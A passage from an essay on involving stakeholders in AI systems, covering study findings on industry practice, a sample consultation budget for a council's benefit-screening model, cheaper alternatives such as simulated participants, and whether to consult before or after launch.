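Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders told them could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that managers were interested only in the possible damage to the company's reputation. More money would not necessarily have helped. An interviewee at a large company told Groves and colleagues that participation there had enough funding and support, but that this brought pressure to produce the desired result. On one project, the instruction was to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The same interviewee thought five years of bad headlines had not affected technology companies' revenue or share prices.

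Companies have little reason to publish what they learn about involving stakeholders. Some see their methods as intellectual property, and others worry about how a failed exercise would look. Each company therefore has to find out for itself which methods waste people's time.

Kallina and colleagues recommend using the law to change these incentives. Their data suggest that a law meant to involve the people affected by a system would have to name them, because regulation seems to have brought in lawyers and risk assessors more reliably. In regulated industries, 59% of respondents had involved the legal or compliance team, compared with 29% elsewhere, and 17% had brought in an outside risk assessor, compared with 2%. Respondents in regulated industries had also involved affected non-users more often (17% against 5%), but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for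 the number of comparisons. Both groups rarely involved the general public, and at about the same rate.

Neither study represents the whole industry. Most of the survey's respondents were men living in Europe, and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. Groves and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about their models' behaviour. But both studies probably attracted people who already cared about participation, so ordinary practice may be worse than these studies suggest.

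### A yearly budget

Complaints about cost are easier to judge with figures for a modest programme. For example, the council that screens housing benefit claims might hold four three-hour sessions a year with 12 claimants and pay everyone €30 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 sessions × 3 hours × 12 people × €30 | €4,320 |
| Facilitation and analysis | 20 days × €500 | €10,000 |
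| Total before any redesign | | €14,320 |

The rates are assumptions, and the council might also have to pay for interpreters, childcare and a room. Participants receive 30% of the money, while most of it pays for preparing sessions and analysing them afterwards. Cutting participants' pay to €10 an hour would save €2,880, or about a fifth of the total, but the council would probably lose the people with the least time to spare.

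The programme has 4,000 recipients and costs €3.58 for each. An equally good panel would cost a charity with 200 clients almost the same in total, or about €71.60 per client. Cost is therefore a much better reason for small organisations than for large ones to limit stakeholder involvement.

The budget also leaves out the cost of making changes. If the claimants' criticisms led to 30 days of development at €600 a day, the council would need another €18,000, more than it had spent on the consultation. An organisation that budgets for consultation but not for redesign will not have the money to fix the problems people report. Nearly half of the practitioners interviewed by Kallina and colleagues said that getting others to act on what stakeholders had said was a key difficulty. A reserve for redesign would at least stop those others from citing a lack of money as a reason to refuse.

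These sums are small for a large public body. The sessions would cost less than 3% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, so expense alone does not explain why they are so rare. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view about AI systems that record children's emergency treatment in hospitals. It argues that methods for involving people exist and that clinicians and families are willing to take part, but that institutions lack a culture that would make consultation a priority. It is a position paper, however, and the researchers work with hospitals, which have at least some money to allocate. Their explanation fits Amsterdam or a large AI company better than it fits the charity with 200 clients.

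### Cheaper methods

An organisation that cannot afford the full programme has other options. The figures below are rough estimates for the same council, using the same daily and hourly rates.

| Method | Cost per year | What the council loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the sessions only after a trigger, say every second year | €7,160 on average | Slow changes that set off no trigger; a panel that already knows the system |
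| Telephone 60 randomly chosen claimants for 20 minutes each | €3,600 | Discussion among claimants; people who do not answer |
| Share one panel among five councils | €2,864 | Knowledge of local conditions |
| Sort existing complaints by subject, two days a quarter | €4,000 | People who do not complain |
| Hold all four sessions, but use AI to help analyse them | €10,320 if it saves eight days | Unusual remarks that the software overlooks |
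| Simulate claimants with a language model | About €1,000 | Evidence about real claimants, and their say in the matter |

Reviewing only after a trigger saves money, but less than the figure suggests. Someone still has to watch for triggers in the years without sessions. When one occurs, the council has to recruit a panel quickly and explain the system to it from the beginning. The council could keep a short list of people who have agreed to come at two weeks' notice, perhaps for a small yearly fee.

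Sampling can show how common a problem is if the sample is large enough. Suppose that 200 of the 4,000 claimants are checked repeatedly. A random sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in five, and a sample of 60 about one time in 20. The council could learn more from the same number of calls by choosing half of the names from people the model has flagged, but it should not then treat the result as representative of all claimants.

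A shared panel works best when the organisations sharing it use the same product for the same purpose. Five councils renting one supplier's model could put the same questions to it and compare the answers. But if the bank in one town closes and people there can no longer get their statements printed, claimants from the other four towns will not know. Each council could keep one session a year for its own claimants and share the rest.

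Complaints are an attractive source because people have already written them. Other organisations have similar material, such as product reviews, which one project examined by Winkler and Spiekermann used in its technical investigation. The main weakness of complaints is that the form affects what people report. If it offers only "delay", "staff conduct" and "other", the interesting complaints will be under "other", and most of the two days a quarter should go on reading those. The council could also telephone a few claimants who have never complained, since they may be content or afraid to complain.

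Organisations can also save time by asking people when they are already in contact with them. De Masi and colleagues propose that a hospital write to a family within 48 hours of recording a child's emergency treatment. The message would list each possible use of the footage, such as debriefing the team or training an algorithm, and let the family allow or refuse each one separately. Until the family answered, the strictest settings would apply. Families would not have to attend a meeting, but the hospital would need software that attaches their choices to the footage wherever it goes. This could be expensive, and De Masi and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals' fragmented records make it difficult.

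AI-assisted analysis can reduce the largest item in the budget. A model can transcribe 12 hours of discussion and group the remarks by subject in minutes, but it may group some of them badly. OpenAI's automated analysis of its public survey missed some concerns, and a single odd remark is often the first sign of a value that nobody has listed. Staff could limit the loss by reading everything the model put under "miscellaneous" and a random tenth of the rest. They should still attend the sessions, because people they have met are harder to dismiss than lines in a summary.

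### Stand-ins and simulated stakeholders

Design teams were using substitutes for stakeholders well before language models could fill that role. Delgado and colleagues describe projects in which teachers stood in for children in the design of a robot, and actors played patients so that researchers could explore what users of a health-counselling bot might need. One industry interviewee sometimes asked colleagues who belonged to the relevant group. The interviewee admitted that technology company employees are "strange in different ways", but found that these colleagues could point out things that would be obvious to anyone who had grown up as they had.

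Colleagues can reasonably stand in for stakeholders for a limited purpose. One who grew up in a family on benefits might see at once that a form asks for a document many claimants don't have. Asking the same colleague whether claimants would accept more checks in return for faster payment would be much riskier, because people in the same community disagree, and someone who has since found a well-paid job may remember the system as it was 15 years ago.

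Language models make it far cheaper to substitute for real participants. Delgado and colleagues note that some researchers already use these models to generate the answers that people might give in a study. The council could describe 200 imaginary claimants of different ages, languages and family situations, and use a model to generate each claimant's answers to questions. The answers could be of some use. Many people have written about the humiliation of repeated inspections, so the answers might well include resentment of them. Staff could then check the logs for people the system had selected more than once.

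The council can learn from simulated claimants what someone in that position might say, but not that the upload page failed last Tuesday or that staff at one office have begun to treat a flag as proof of guilt. A review after launch is supposed to find such problems. The council also should not count simulated claimants' votes, because there is no reason to expect them to split in the same proportions as those of real claimants.

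The objection is stronger for anyone who thinks that people have a right to be heard, because even a perfect simulation would leave the claimants with no part in the decision. The agents that Anthis and colleagues tested come closer to involving people because they start with interviews of real people, but those interviews also mean that they save less time.

Staff could sensibly use simulated stakeholders to prepare for real sessions. They could test their questions on a model, discard the confusing ones and draw up a list of possible problems. If they wanted to rely on the simulation further, they could compare its answers with 20 real interviews each year, though those interviews may be enough to make the simulation unnecessary.

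### Before launch or after

Some would argue that an organisation with little money should spend all of it on involving stakeholders before launch. Work by Kallina and colleagues partly supports this view. They hold that a system's objective has the most fundamental effect on its values, and that companies rarely let stakeholders influence it. A team can quickly change an objective while it is still on paper. After launch, it faces the Collingridge dilemma, in which a system becomes harder to change as its effects become clearer, as happened to San Francisco's school district.

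This is a strong argument for starting early, but not for spending everything then. Extra workshops in 2021 could not have revealed the reversal of bias in Amsterdam's pilot, because it had not happened yet. Additional early sessions also tend to repeat one another. Delgado and colleagues ask at what point participation brings diminishing returns, and nobody seems to have answered by comparing similar systems whose teams spent the same sum at different times. It is still reasonable to expect a team to learn less from a tenth workshop about a planned system than from a first conversation with people who have lived with the deployed one. Kallina and colleagues themselves want involvement from the start and throughout.

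Part of the early budget should go on tools that reveal later problems, such as a record of how often the system selects each person or a complaint form with useful categories. Developers can add these cheaply before launch, but adding them three years later may require a new contract with the supplier.

Suppose the council has €40,000 for a model it expects to use for five years. Holding four sessions every year would cost €71,600 over that period. The council could instead hold one full round before launch for €14,320 and spend €4,000 a year on sorting complaints. That leaves €5,680, enough for about nine days of a developer's time. Nine days will probably not be enough to repair a serious fault, and the only remedy the council could then afford would be to switch the model off. It should decide before launch whether it is willing to do that, and keep enough trained staff to check claims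 by hand, which will cost more than the panel.
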